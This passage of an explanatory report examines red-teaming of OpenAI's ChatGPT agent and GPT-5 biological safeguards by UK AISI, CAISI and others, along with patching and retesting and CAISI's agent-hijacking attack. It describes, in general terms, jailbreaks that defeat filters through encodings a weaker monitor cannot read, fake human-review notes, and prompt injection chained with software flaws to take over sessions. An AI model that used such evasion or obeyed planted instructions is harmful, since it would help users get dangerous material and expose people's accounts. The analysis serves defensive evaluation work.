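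The monitor may not have stopped all the other jailbreaks in time. OpenAI wrote that these jailbreaks produced "content to the user that is subsequently flagged", which could mean that the user saw some text before the monitor flagged it. On the API, OpenAI may interrupt an answer partway through instead of holding it back, so an attacker it has not yet flagged might see the beginning. But OpenAI may have worded the sentence loosely, since elsewhere it describes the two filters as a system that blocks unsafe output. Either way, testers of a system like this should record what the user received as well as whether the monitor raised a flag.

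### Reused monitors and new tests

Because GPT-5 reused ChatGPT agent's two filters, OpenAI ran no new tests of its own on them and reprinted the July figures in the GPT-5 system card. The topical classifier had caught 96 percent of biology-related text in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. The reasoning monitor had caught 84 percent of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set that biology experts had labeled by hand. That set included jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version and answers on the border between high and low risk.

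Reusing the figures was partly reasonable, because the monitor judges text and it should matter little which model wrote it. But GPT-5 was trained to give safe completions, which replace many refusals with partial, general answers. More of its text may therefore lie near the border between low and high risk, where classification is hardest. GPT-5 was also the first model that OpenAI both treated as High capability in biology and offered through its API. The July figures could not show whether either change made the monitor less reliable.

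Even newly measured average failure rates would have been a poor guide to universal jailbreaks. Suppose the model's training fails on 8 percent of difficult prompts and the monitor misses 16 percent of dangerous answers. If these failures were independent, only about 1.3 percent of the prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reached the user. But an attacker does not choose prompts at random, and after many failures may find a method that works and use it for every later question. Such a method may succeed nearly every time even if it is missing from a fixed test set, so the developer needs people to search for it.

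Outsiders did most of the searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5. They included UK AISI, FAR.AI, participants in an online red-teaming arena run by the security startup Gray Swan, and the 19 biology specialists OpenAI hired to attack the model through the API.

| Testers of GPT-5 | Effort | Past the model's refusals | Past every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Not published | Several jailbreaks, with no loss of quality | One |
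| FAR.AI | 80 hours in one week | Several partial vulnerabilities, including one general-purpose technique | One possible attack, with much worse answers |
| Gray Swan participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, in six groups | None in a sample of 60 |
| 19 biology specialists | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, three of them practically useful for weapons development | None of those three |

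The last row shows why the search needed people who understood biology. Most of the 46 reports contained some forbidden material, but OpenAI considered only three specific and actionable enough to be of practical use, so a simple count of jailbreaks would have greatly exaggerated the danger. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and a different expert might have counted more or fewer reports as useful.

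The Gray Swan result looks strong for the monitor. About one attempt in a hundred led to a high-quality jailbreak report, and OpenAI reviewed ten examples from each of the six groups. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and that the other two were grading errors, not dangerous answers. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, catching all 58 is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 5 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that because the 58 came from only six kinds of attack, and examples of the same kind are likely to succeed or fail together.

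OpenAI wrote that the monitor "would have" blocked these answers, and said the same of the three useful reports from the biology specialists. This suggests that it checked the answers against the monitor afterward. If the attackers got little feedback from the final monitor, they had little chance to adapt to it, so its catching their answers is weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who designs the whole method around it.

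UK AISI had studied the monitor for months and could read its chain of thought, so it was much better placed to design such a method, and it succeeded. FAR.AI also attacked the complete system but found no end-to-end jailbreak that produced high-quality answers. OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards across three campaigns. In the results it published for GPT-5, only UK AISI got good answers past every layer. One such success shows that the layers could fail together, which dozens of blocked attacks from less informed testers could not rule out. It does not show how often ordinary attackers would get past them.

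### No published biological findings from CAISI

OpenAI wrote that both CAISI and UK AISI evaluated GPT-5's safeguards, but it gave only UK AISI's results. For ChatGPT agent, the only sign of a CAISI finding is that CAISI may have helped find the seven attacks. The US government has not supplied CAISI's results either. NIST's September 2025 notice credited CAISI with helping to identify security issues, but it did not mention biology and referred readers to the companies' accounts.

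Since then, neither OpenAI nor the US government appears to have published a specific finding by CAISI about the biological safeguards of either product. As of early December 2026, no entry on NIST's list of news from the center announced one. Some of CAISI's later publications include GPT-5, but for other purposes.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025, used GPT-5 as one of four American reference models in a comparison with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the testers applied a common jailbreaking technique, the reference models responded to 8 percent of overtly malicious requests, while DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent. The notice gives no separate figure for GPT-5 or for biology. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, includes GPT-5 only in comparisons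 of ability and political censorship.

CAISI has since published results on the biological safeguards of newer models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a private set of sensitive biological questions to compare GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI tested the American models with their public safeguards switched on, and found that they answered fewer of the questions, and in less detail, than GLM-5.2 did. The benchmark measures whether a model complies and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. It is useful for comparing models, but it relies on jailbreaks that are already public, whereas UK AISI searched for new attacks on OpenAI's safeguards.

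CAISI may have found no new weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, or it may have reported some to OpenAI privately. OpenAI could settle this by stating how many of the findings came from each institute, without revealing any attack.

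## Repairing the weaknesses and testing again

UK AISI's attacks could improve the safeguards only if OpenAI worked out why each one succeeded and changed something before the next round of testing.

### From report to repair

OpenAI triaged UK AISI's reports. Triaging a report means deciding how serious the fault is, what causes it and who should fix it, and it usually starts with reproducing the attack. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an attack that worked once may fail the next ten times. If engineers cannot reproduce it, they cannot tell whether a later change has stopped it.

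The two teams discussed problems at roughly weekly meetings, and UK AISI also worked directly with OpenAI's technical staff on particular faults. OpenAI then built special test configurations to follow up the results. Suppose an attack succeeded because the topical classifier did not recognize the text as biology. A configuration that sent the same text straight to the reasoning monitor would show whether this second filter also missed it, in which case OpenAI would have two faults to repair. Anthropic, which was working with both institutes in the same months, kept daily communication channels open with them during critical phases.

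More than a dozen reports in about 14 weeks is roughly one a week. OpenAI must often have been repairing one fault while UK AISI looked for the next, so the system kept changing during testing, which makes results from different rounds harder to compare. If an old attack stopped working in July, the cause may have been the repair or an unrelated change to the product.

Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, described the same cycle in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He said that after the institute shares its findings, the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". They decide what to fix, how to fix it, and by when.

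### Three kinds of repair

OpenAI divided its repairs into product engineering, policy enforcement, and further training of the classifiers. It did not say how many reports led to each kind of repair, or whether every report led to one.

Engineering repairs change the software around the models, such as the code that decides which text goes to the filters and what happens after a filter raises a flag. Such a fault usually has a definite cause, and correcting it fixes the fault for every question an attacker might ask. Engineers can check the repair with an ordinary software test.

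OpenAI called the second kind "policy enforcement implementation fixes" and gave no example. The phrase suggests that the rule was right but the system applied it wrongly. For instance, a monitor might classify an answer correctly, but a wrong setting for that class might let it through. The phrase could also refer to the process for banning accounts, although UK AISI worked with bans switched off.

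Training repairs are less certain. OpenAI labels dangerous text that a classifier missed, then trains the classifier further on it to recognize similar text. Nobody can know in advance how well this will work against attacks that look different. The classifier may also start to block more harmless text. On OpenAI's difficult test set for the reasoning monitor, about 65 percent of what the monitor flagged was forbidden, and the rest was permitted biology. Ordinary traffic contains a different mix, but the figure shows that the monitor could hardly become stricter without hindering more scientists. A proper check of a training repair therefore needs harmless questions as well as attacks. OpenAI did not publish before-and-after results for any of these repairs.

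Engineers can often either stop one attack or fix the weakness behind it. When government testers disguised harmful requests with ciphers and swapped characters, Anthropic improved its detection to work regardless of the encoding. Blocking only the testers' ciphers would have been quicker, but an attacker could have switched to another. OpenAI did not say whether its patches for the seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent covered only those attacks or the wider classes they belonged to. This matters more than the number of attacks, because an attacker can often get around a narrow patch by changing a detail.

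### Flaws in the product's configuration

OpenAI made several product changes to fix the configuration flaws that UK AISI had found, which had let malicious content bypass moderation.

Such flaws arise easily in a product with as many routes for text as ChatGPT agent, because engineers have to connect the filters to each route. If they miss one, or a later change to the product disconnects one, text on that route can bypass both filters.

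A component test misses such a gap because the tester gives the text directly to the filter. The chance that the finished product catches a piece of dangerous text is the chance that the text reaches the filter multiplied by the chance that the filter then recognizes it. A component test measures only the second number. If a filter recognizes 95 percent of dangerous text but an attacker finds a route that bypasses it, the filter catches none of the text sent that way, and training it further will not change this.

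An end-to-end test can find the gap if the tester tries the right route, because the tester uses the product as a customer would and checks the output. After each change to the product, the developer can also send harmless marked text along every known route and check that the filters recorded it, but this does not reveal routes the developer has overlooked.

OpenAI said that the filters ran on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. This may be consistent with the configuration flaws, since OpenAI could have fixed them before launch, or the filters could have scanned every conversation but not every piece of text in it. OpenAI gave no dates for these repairs. The July system card lists a "system reliability" above 99.9 percent for each filter but does not define the term. If it means that the filter nearly always returned a verdict when the system called it, the figure would not account for text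 that the system never sent to the filter.

### Turning known attacks into a test

After repairing a fault, defenders can run the jailbreak that exposed it against every later version of the safeguards, to check whether the repair worked and whether a later change has undone it. OpenAI improved its monitoring by measuring it against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, but did not publish the monitors' score on this set.

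OpenAI did publish a related score, the reasoning monitor's 84 percent on its difficult test set. An earlier version of the monitor had failed on every jailbreak in that set, so it is much harder than a random sample of dangerous requests. But it may be easier than a new attack, since the defenders had already studied these jailbreaks. OpenAI did not say whether it had trained the new monitor on similar examples.

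In an invented example, testers find ten universal jailbreaks and use each to get 20 dangerous answers, 200 in all. The monitor catches 40, or 20 percent. The developer then trains the monitor on examples of all ten methods and tests it again on 200 new answers produced with the same methods. It now catches 190, or 95 percent.

Then a new team tries five jailbreaks the developer has never seen, again collecting 20 answers from each. Three are variations on the old methods, and the monitor catches 19 of the 20 answers from each. The other two use a different idea, and the monitor catches only two of the 20 from each.

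| Attacks in the invented example | Dangerous answers | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten known methods, after training | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Three variations on known methods | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Two methods based on a new idea | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All five new methods together | 100 | 61 | 61% |

The 95 percent score is accurate for the methods it covers, but it overstates the protection against the new team's attacks. Even the 61 percent average overstates it, because an attacker who finds one of the last two methods will use that one every time. The monitor would then miss nine answers in ten. An attacker who needed a hundred answers would still raise about ten flags, and the outcome would depend on how quickly the developer acted on them.

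Developers can get a better estimate by keeping some jailbreaks out of training and using them only for testing. They have to hold back whole methods, because splitting the 200 answers at random would put every method in both the training and test sets and keep the score misleadingly high. Holding back two of the seven universal attacks leaves only five to train on, though the developer can add the other two to the training data after the test. Developers can also keep asking skilled people for new attacks, as OpenAI did with UK AISI.

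A real case similar to the invented one arose a year later, with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. OpenAI tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6 percent without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10 percent of the tasks at first and on none after further repairs. Yet UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Although some of those rounds may have come before the repairs, and UK AISI could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, stopping one strong attack was little evidence that the safeguards would stop others.

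The same caution applies to a more recent result. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI attributed this improvement in the model's own refusals to new training techniques. How much of the improvement would hold against a new jailbreak method depends on what the tests contain.

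### Flaws found after launch

OpenAI expected some jailbreaks to turn up only after release, so it set up what it calls a rapid remediation protocol for universal jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. It adopted the protocol for GPT-5 too. OpenAI learns of vulnerabilities mainly from staff who watch social media and other outside sites, researchers who submit attacks through the bug bounty, and searches of its own traffic for jailbreaks in biological queries.

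OpenAI assigned every report to a dedicated team. The team may check that the jailbreak is reproducible, confirm that the safeguards missed it, and patch the automated systems. It may also update the content policy and the safety tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining. Patching a filter is usually quicker than retraining because the filters are separate from the main model. The team also regularly reviews the vulnerabilities and the repairs.

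The protocol is best suited to jailbreaks that people post online or submit for a reward, because this alerts OpenAI. Someone who wants to build a weapon has every reason to keep a jailbreak secret, so OpenAI would have to notice the attack in its traffic. That may be difficult if the attack is designed to look harmless to the filters. OpenAI's best chance of detecting it is probably to notice the attacker's failed attempts.

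OpenAI set no public deadline for repairs. Within one business day, it fixed the security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent, but it has not published repair times for any of the biological jailbreaks.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that developers listen to outside researchers' reports but dispute how serious a finding is, set the timetable alone and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tested both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, but this complaint draws on experience with several developers and does not single out OpenAI. They also object that OpenAI's biological bug bounty places all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable while an attack still works, but if it lasts after the repair, outsiders cannot find out how long the repair took or whether it held. Barton-Cooper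 and Gleave propose that an independent body collect reports and publish how often jailbreaks occur, how serious they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them, none of which would help an attacker.

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (UK AISI) were more positive about bounties. They said the new programs at OpenAI and Anthropic could be a useful strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

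FAR.AI's findings on GPT-5 show how a known fault can remain unfixed at launch. OpenAI wrote that it was acting on "some" of them and would strengthen the system after deployment. For any findings it had not addressed, it referred readers to its discussion of remaining risks. That discussion covers only broad subjects, such as gray areas in the policy and the difficulty of identifying API users, so readers cannot tell which findings were still unfixed.

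### What retesting is on record

A developer can rerun an old attack after a repair and confirm that it now fails. The original testers can also look for a small change to the attack that defeats the repair, because they understand why the attack worked. UK AISI has published little about either kind of check on particular attacks.

| Product tested | What UK AISI found | Repair on record | Retest on record |
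|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology (July 2025) | Seven universal attacks, probably most or all by UK AISI | All patched | OpenAI planned to share the updated system; no result for the seven |
| GPT-5, biology (August 2025) | One jailbreak past every layer | Patch in progress at launch | No result |
| GPT-5.5, cyber (April 2026) | One universal jailbreak | Several updates | UK AISI could not verify the final version |
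| GPT-5.6, cyber (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Work on each reported jailbreak | Several rounds; no result for the launch version |

Some retesting took place before ChatGPT agent was released. There were four rounds of attack and patching, and each new round tested the previous repairs, at least indirectly. But when OpenAI reported on July 17 that it had patched all seven attacks, it said it would share the updated system with the testers for further work, so the final patches had apparently not been through a complete government retest by the time of release.

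The GPT-5 tests partly filled this gap, because GPT-5 used the same two filters. OpenAI did not say whether the jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards was a new attack or a variation on one of the seven. If it was a variation, one of the July patches was too narrow.

At launch, OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched". In its longer account five weeks later, OpenAI did not say whether it had finished the patch or whether UK AISI had tried the attack again. UK AISI's own short post gave no retest results either. The closest thing to a retest result is OpenAI's report that UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end. That is good evidence that the repairs as a whole had an effect, but it does not show that any particular repair worked.

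OpenAI was more open about an incomplete retest in 2026. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and gave UK AISI another version to test. A configuration problem in that version prevented UK AISI from verifying that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

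OpenAI did not explain the problem or say how much time remained before the release. Finding the jailbreak had taken six hours, and rerunning a known attack on a working copy should normally take much less. A short delay would probably have been enough to check whether the original attack still worked, although searching for variations would have taken longer. The New York Times reported the following month that Davies's team had gotten hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, apparently in the same test. The article did not mention a successful retest.

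Right after this result, OpenAI wrote that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". Those campaigns were separate tests by other outside red-teamers, so the statement does not cover UK AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI made a similar statement about the biological jailbreaks from its own test campaigns. Both statements cover only attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

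For GPT-5.6, UK AISI completed several rounds of attack and repair. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak UK AISI reported. OpenAI also said that UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

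## CAISI's security test of the released ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, CAISI tested whether an outsider could take over another person's session with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI has described this test in more detail than any other CAISI test, although it was not about biology. CAISI built an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws behind it within one business day.

In this test, the potential victim was the user, who in a biological test is the attacker seeking information that OpenAI forbids. A customer might log the agent into an email account and a few shops, then leave it to run an errand while a stranger tries to take control of it.

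### Agent hijacking

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by CAISI's staff, defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, causing the agent to take unintended, harmful actions. The data can be an email, a file or a website. The attack is possible because an agent usually receives its developer's instructions and the material for its task as one input, and the model may mistake part of the material for an instruction.

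OpenAI expected such attacks and warned in the system card that they could do more damage than attacks on its earlier products, because ChatGPT agent had access to more tools at once. OpenAI trained the model to ignore planted instructions and added filters that it could quickly update for new attacks. The agent was supposed to ask the user before taking certain actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as a bank's, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also restricted what the terminal could fetch from the internet, and it turned off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not steal data from it.

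The training worked much better against some attacks than others. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model ignored irrelevant instructions and attempts at data theft on web pages in 99.5 percent of artificial examples. When a planted instruction required it to fetch sensitive data, it resisted only 67 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the o3 version of Operator. These tests covered the model alone, so the other defenses might have stopped many of the attacks that fooled it. Several cybersecurity organizations also tried prompt injections during the product's development, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

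### Two flaws that seemed harmless

CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. OpenAI called the work a new kind of collaboration and a preliminary step into red-teaming agents. By attacking the released version, CAISI could show what an attacker might do to real customers, but those customers were already using a product with the flaws CAISI found. OpenAI released the product on July 17, so if the whole test took place in July, the public version contained the flaws for about two weeks at most. OpenAI has not said whether anyone else exploited them.

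The testers found two new conventional vulnerabilities, meaning errors in ordinary software rather than in the model's behavior. At first, CAISI thought other security measures in the product's design would prevent anyone from exploiting them. It later found a way around those measures by combining the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack. The combined attack also got past several of OpenAI's AI-based protections.

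Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The damage would have depended on what the user had connected. It would have been small for someone who only wanted a summary of public news pages, but with access to a work email account, the attacker might have read confidential messages and sent new ones in the user's name. OpenAI has published no technical details or severity rating, so outsiders cannot tell how common the necessary circumstances were.

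### Why the attack needed two kinds of expertise

A conventional vulnerability is often harmless as long as attackers cannot reach it. For example, a program may accept dangerous commands only from other programs on the same private network. If an AI agent works inside that network and also reads web pages written by strangers, a stranger may be able to hijack the agent and make it send such a command. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, likewise describes prompt injection as a common first step toward misusing an agent's tools. OpenAI has not explained how the parts of CAISI's attack fit together, but this pattern could explain how two apparently useless flaws became dangerous.

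CAISI's team had experts in both cybersecurity and the security of AI agents. A security specialist working alone might have recorded the two flaws as minor, and a machine-learning specialist might have hijacked the agent but found that the product's other restrictions limited what it could do.

The institute also had experience with hijacking agents. In January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it published hijacking experiments on agents powered by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. New attacks developed for this model with UK AISI's red-teamers succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks the team had set aside for testing. NIST also reported that the testers could often get an agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address. An attacker who can do that can go on to a conventional cyberattack, so the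 experiments had already linked agent hijacking to conventional cyberattacks in a simulated setting.

CAISI used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI presented this as an example of how AI can help with security testing, but did not say what the agent contributed.

Defenders also need both kinds of expertise. A NIST notice on AI agent security in the Federal Register (2026) mentions conventional measures such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs, and newer ones such as an instruction hierarchy, which defines whose instructions a model should prioritize.

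### What OpenAI could fix in a day

CAISI reported the attacks to OpenAI immediately. OpenAI has not said what it changed in the following business day, or whether CAISI tried the attack again. If the attack needed both conventional flaws, repairing either one would have stopped it. The fix therefore probably closed one route into the product but left the broader problem of agent hijacking, which is much harder to eliminate. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection was likely to remain a long-term security challenge, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*.

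Outside researchers have since found other flaws in the ordinary software around OpenAI's models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes a conventional web vulnerability that could have let an attacker run a hidden agent inside a victim's organization. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers got around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode in November 2026.

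### What a 50 percent success rate means

An attack that works about half the time is practical because a few attempts are usually enough. This success rate also covers the full attack chain against the released product, whereas OpenAI's 67 percent resistance figure covers only the model's own behavior.

OpenAI did not publish the number of trials, though doing so would not have helped an attacker. If CAISI succeeded in five of ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19 to 81 percent. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, it would run from about 40 to 60 percent. CAISI's 2026 draft guidance recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov. The draft concerns automated benchmarks, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains, but the same advice makes sense for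 a red team.

It is also unclear what counted as an attempt. If each trial began when the agent opened a page the attacker had prepared, the rate leaves out the difficulty of getting an agent to visit that page. The figure therefore does not measure an ordinary customer's chance of becoming a victim. It also does not show which step failed in the unsuccessful attempts. Three steps that each work 80 percent of the time give an overall success rate of 51 percent, but so would two nearly perfect steps and one that works about half the time.

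The effect of repeated attempts is also uncertain. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance, an attacker with three tries would succeed at least once 88 percent of the time. But the attack may have always worked in some settings and never in others, in which case retrying would not help. CAISI's earlier experiments fell between these extremes. Across five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25. If every attempt at each task had an independent 57 percent chance, the average after 25 would have been almost exactly 100 percent. Some tasks were much harder than others, and repeated attempts helped less on the harder ones.

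The figure does not show how ChatGPT agent compares with other products. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) collects reported success rates for similar attacks that range from 24 to 98 percent, and warns against treating them as one measure. The rates depend on the agent, its defenses and what the researchers counted as success. A fair comparison would test several products with the same kinds of attack. CAISI later helped analyze a competition of this sort, run by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others.

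### How the test relates to the biological work

CAISI took part in both the security test and the biological tests of ChatGPT agent, and both kinds of testing continued after the product's release. In both, testers who examined the whole product found faults in the software around the model.

OpenAI's biological threat model lists agent hijacking and account takeover among the vulnerabilities that someone seeking a weapon might exploit. An attacker who controlled a stranger's session might send forbidden requests in the stranger's name, and OpenAI might then ban the wrong person, though the biological filters would still check the text. OpenAI has not said that CAISI tried this.

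The defenses differ because the attacker can be either an outsider or the user. A request for confirmation can protect a user from an outsider, but a user who wants dangerous information will confirm. Bans do little against someone working through another person's account. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's agent security evaluations separately from its national security evaluations, which cover dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

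| | Biological safeguard tests | Agent security test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider |
| Attacker's goal | Forbidden biological information | Control of the user's session |
| Government tester with published findings | Mainly UK AISI | CAISI |
| Result for ChatGPT agent | Seven universal attacks | Two vulnerabilities, combined in an attack that worked about 50% of the time |
| Repair time | Not published | Within one business day |

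Some press summaries blurred these differences. The day after ChatGPT agent's launch, before OpenAI had disclosed CAISI's security test, VentureBeat reported on the seven universal attacks and then listed attack types, including "complete session compromise". A reader could easily conclude that government testers had found seven ways to take over a session, but the seven attacks were on the biological safeguards. VentureBeat also wrote that 16 "PhD security researchers" had 40 hours to test the product, but the 16 had doctorates relevant to biosafety, and FAR.AI did the 40 hours of testing.

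CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, published in September, described the two tests in separate paragraphs. It reported that OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws could not be exploited and that CAISI proved them wrong, whereas OpenAI wrote that CAISI itself first thought this but kept working on the flaws.

The official accounts also make the tests easy to confuse. NIST's September notice named UK AISI as a partner in all of this work, but OpenAI credited the agent test to CAISI alone. The term "prompt injection" adds to the confusion because Anthropic used it for hidden instructions that fooled its jailbreak classifiers, such as a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. That attack helps a user get forbidden material from a model and does not involve taking over anyone's session.

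The 50 percent figure and the one-day fix both come from the security test. The figure does not measure the chance of getting biological weapons help from ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI did not fix all the biological jailbreaks as quickly. It was still patching one of them when it released GPT-5.

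## Judging whether the safeguards were strong enough

OpenAI could argue that its earlier models were not capable enough to help a novice make a biological weapon. It could not rule this out for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5, so its case for releasing them rested on the safeguards. The published evidence suggests that those safeguards would have stopped most people who tried to misuse the products. There is much weaker evidence that they would have stopped a skilled attacker who found one method that worked and kept using it.

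### OpenAI's case for launching

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed confidential reports, which the system cards summarize, and found that ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 met this standard. OpenAI published no number to define "sufficiently", such as the share of attacks the filters must stop or the hours a skilled attacker must need to get past them.

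In both system cards, OpenAI estimated that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months, which in practice requires a universal jailbreak. It accepted that someone might discover one after launch, but considered this risk low enough because such a jailbreak would be hard to find, OpenAI might ban people who looked for one or report them to the police, and it expected to hear about publicly known jailbreaks and fix them.

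This argument is more modest than OpenAI's robustness claim that users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it has identified. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it was still patching a jailbreak that evaded every layer. The filters alone could not support the robustness claim then, so the case for launching depended on bans and quick repairs.

Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive mitigations. That is a good reason to have safeguards, but it doesn't show whether these were strong enough. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, called OpenAI's approach industry-leading. It praised the precautionary High rating, the detailed system card and the outside red-teaming, but it also listed open questions whose answers, it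 wrote, would determine whether the framework could prevent misuse.

### What each layer caught

OpenAI measured the model's training and the two filters separately. The filter results are the same for both products because GPT-5 reused ChatGPT agent's filters.

| Layer | Test material | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training: safe answers | Difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates | 87.9% | 92.1% |
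| Model's training: safe answers | Risky and borderline prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% | 95.7% |
| Topical classifier: biology text caught | Sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Reasoning monitor: dangerous text caught | Deliberately difficult set | 83.8% | 83.8% |

In the two rows on training, GPT-5 did better than the agent on the experts' prompts but slightly worse on the prompts resembling real traffic. OpenAI did not publish the size of either set of prompts, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

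The topical classifier's score depends largely on its threshold, which OpenAI set to catch at least 95 percent of the biology-related text in the sample. A lower threshold would have caught more of this text but also flagged more text about other things. About a quarter of what the classifier flagged was not about biology, but these mistakes do little harm because the reasoning monitor then checks the flagged text.

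Multiplying the figures gives a rough estimate of how well the layers might work together. Suppose experts send ChatGPT agent 1,000 difficult prompts. The model gives an unsafe answer to 121 of them. The topical classifier misses about 5 of these and passes 116 to the reasoning monitor, which misses about 19. In total, about 24 unsafe answers reach the user, or 2.4 percent of the prompts. For gpt-5-thinking, including the topical classifier's misses raises the earlier estimate of 1.3 percent to about 1.5 percent.

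On these figures, the filters block about four dangerous answers for every one that gets through. An attacker who needed 100 dangerous answers would have to send about 4,200 prompts and would trigger about 400 blocks. Few people could do that without attracting attention, so the calculation supports OpenAI's view that someone without a universal jailbreak would make little progress.

### Why the layers can fail together

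The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning that an answer that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. There are good reasons to doubt this.

OpenAI measured each layer on different material. It tested the model on prompts from people trying to jailbreak it, but tested the topical classifier on something like ordinary conversation, where few people disguise questions about biology. The classifier might therefore miss far more than 4 percent of the text an attacker produces. OpenAI made the reasoning monitor's test set deliberately difficult, so the monitor may catch more than 84 percent of plainly dangerous answers. The true combined rate could be higher or lower than 2.4 percent, and OpenAI published no test that ran the same prompts through all three layers.

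One disguise can also defeat several layers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems, describes an attacker who talks to a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. The main model answers in full, and the monitor flags nothing. In this case, the main model's greater ability makes the whole system easier to attack.

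Sometimes the layers compensate for each other's weaknesses. A cover story may lead the model to treat a harmful request as innocent, but the monitor can still block a detailed answer about a dangerous pathogen, whatever the story was. This is the best argument for a separate monitor that checks the answer.

Even an accurate average would not show whether the 24 successful prompts share a method. If all 24 use one trick that never fails, an attacker has a universal jailbreak, but if each uses a different trick, an attacker cannot predict which prompt will work next. OpenAI could have told these cases apart by grouping the successful prompts by method.

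### What the other red teams found

Red teams look directly for a trick that works every time. As with GPT-5, several groups attacked ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards before its release.

| Testers of ChatGPT agent | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 experts with biosafety-related doctorates | Tried to get high scores for dangerous content through a prerelease web version | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
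| FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Four rounds of attack and repair | Seven universal attacks |

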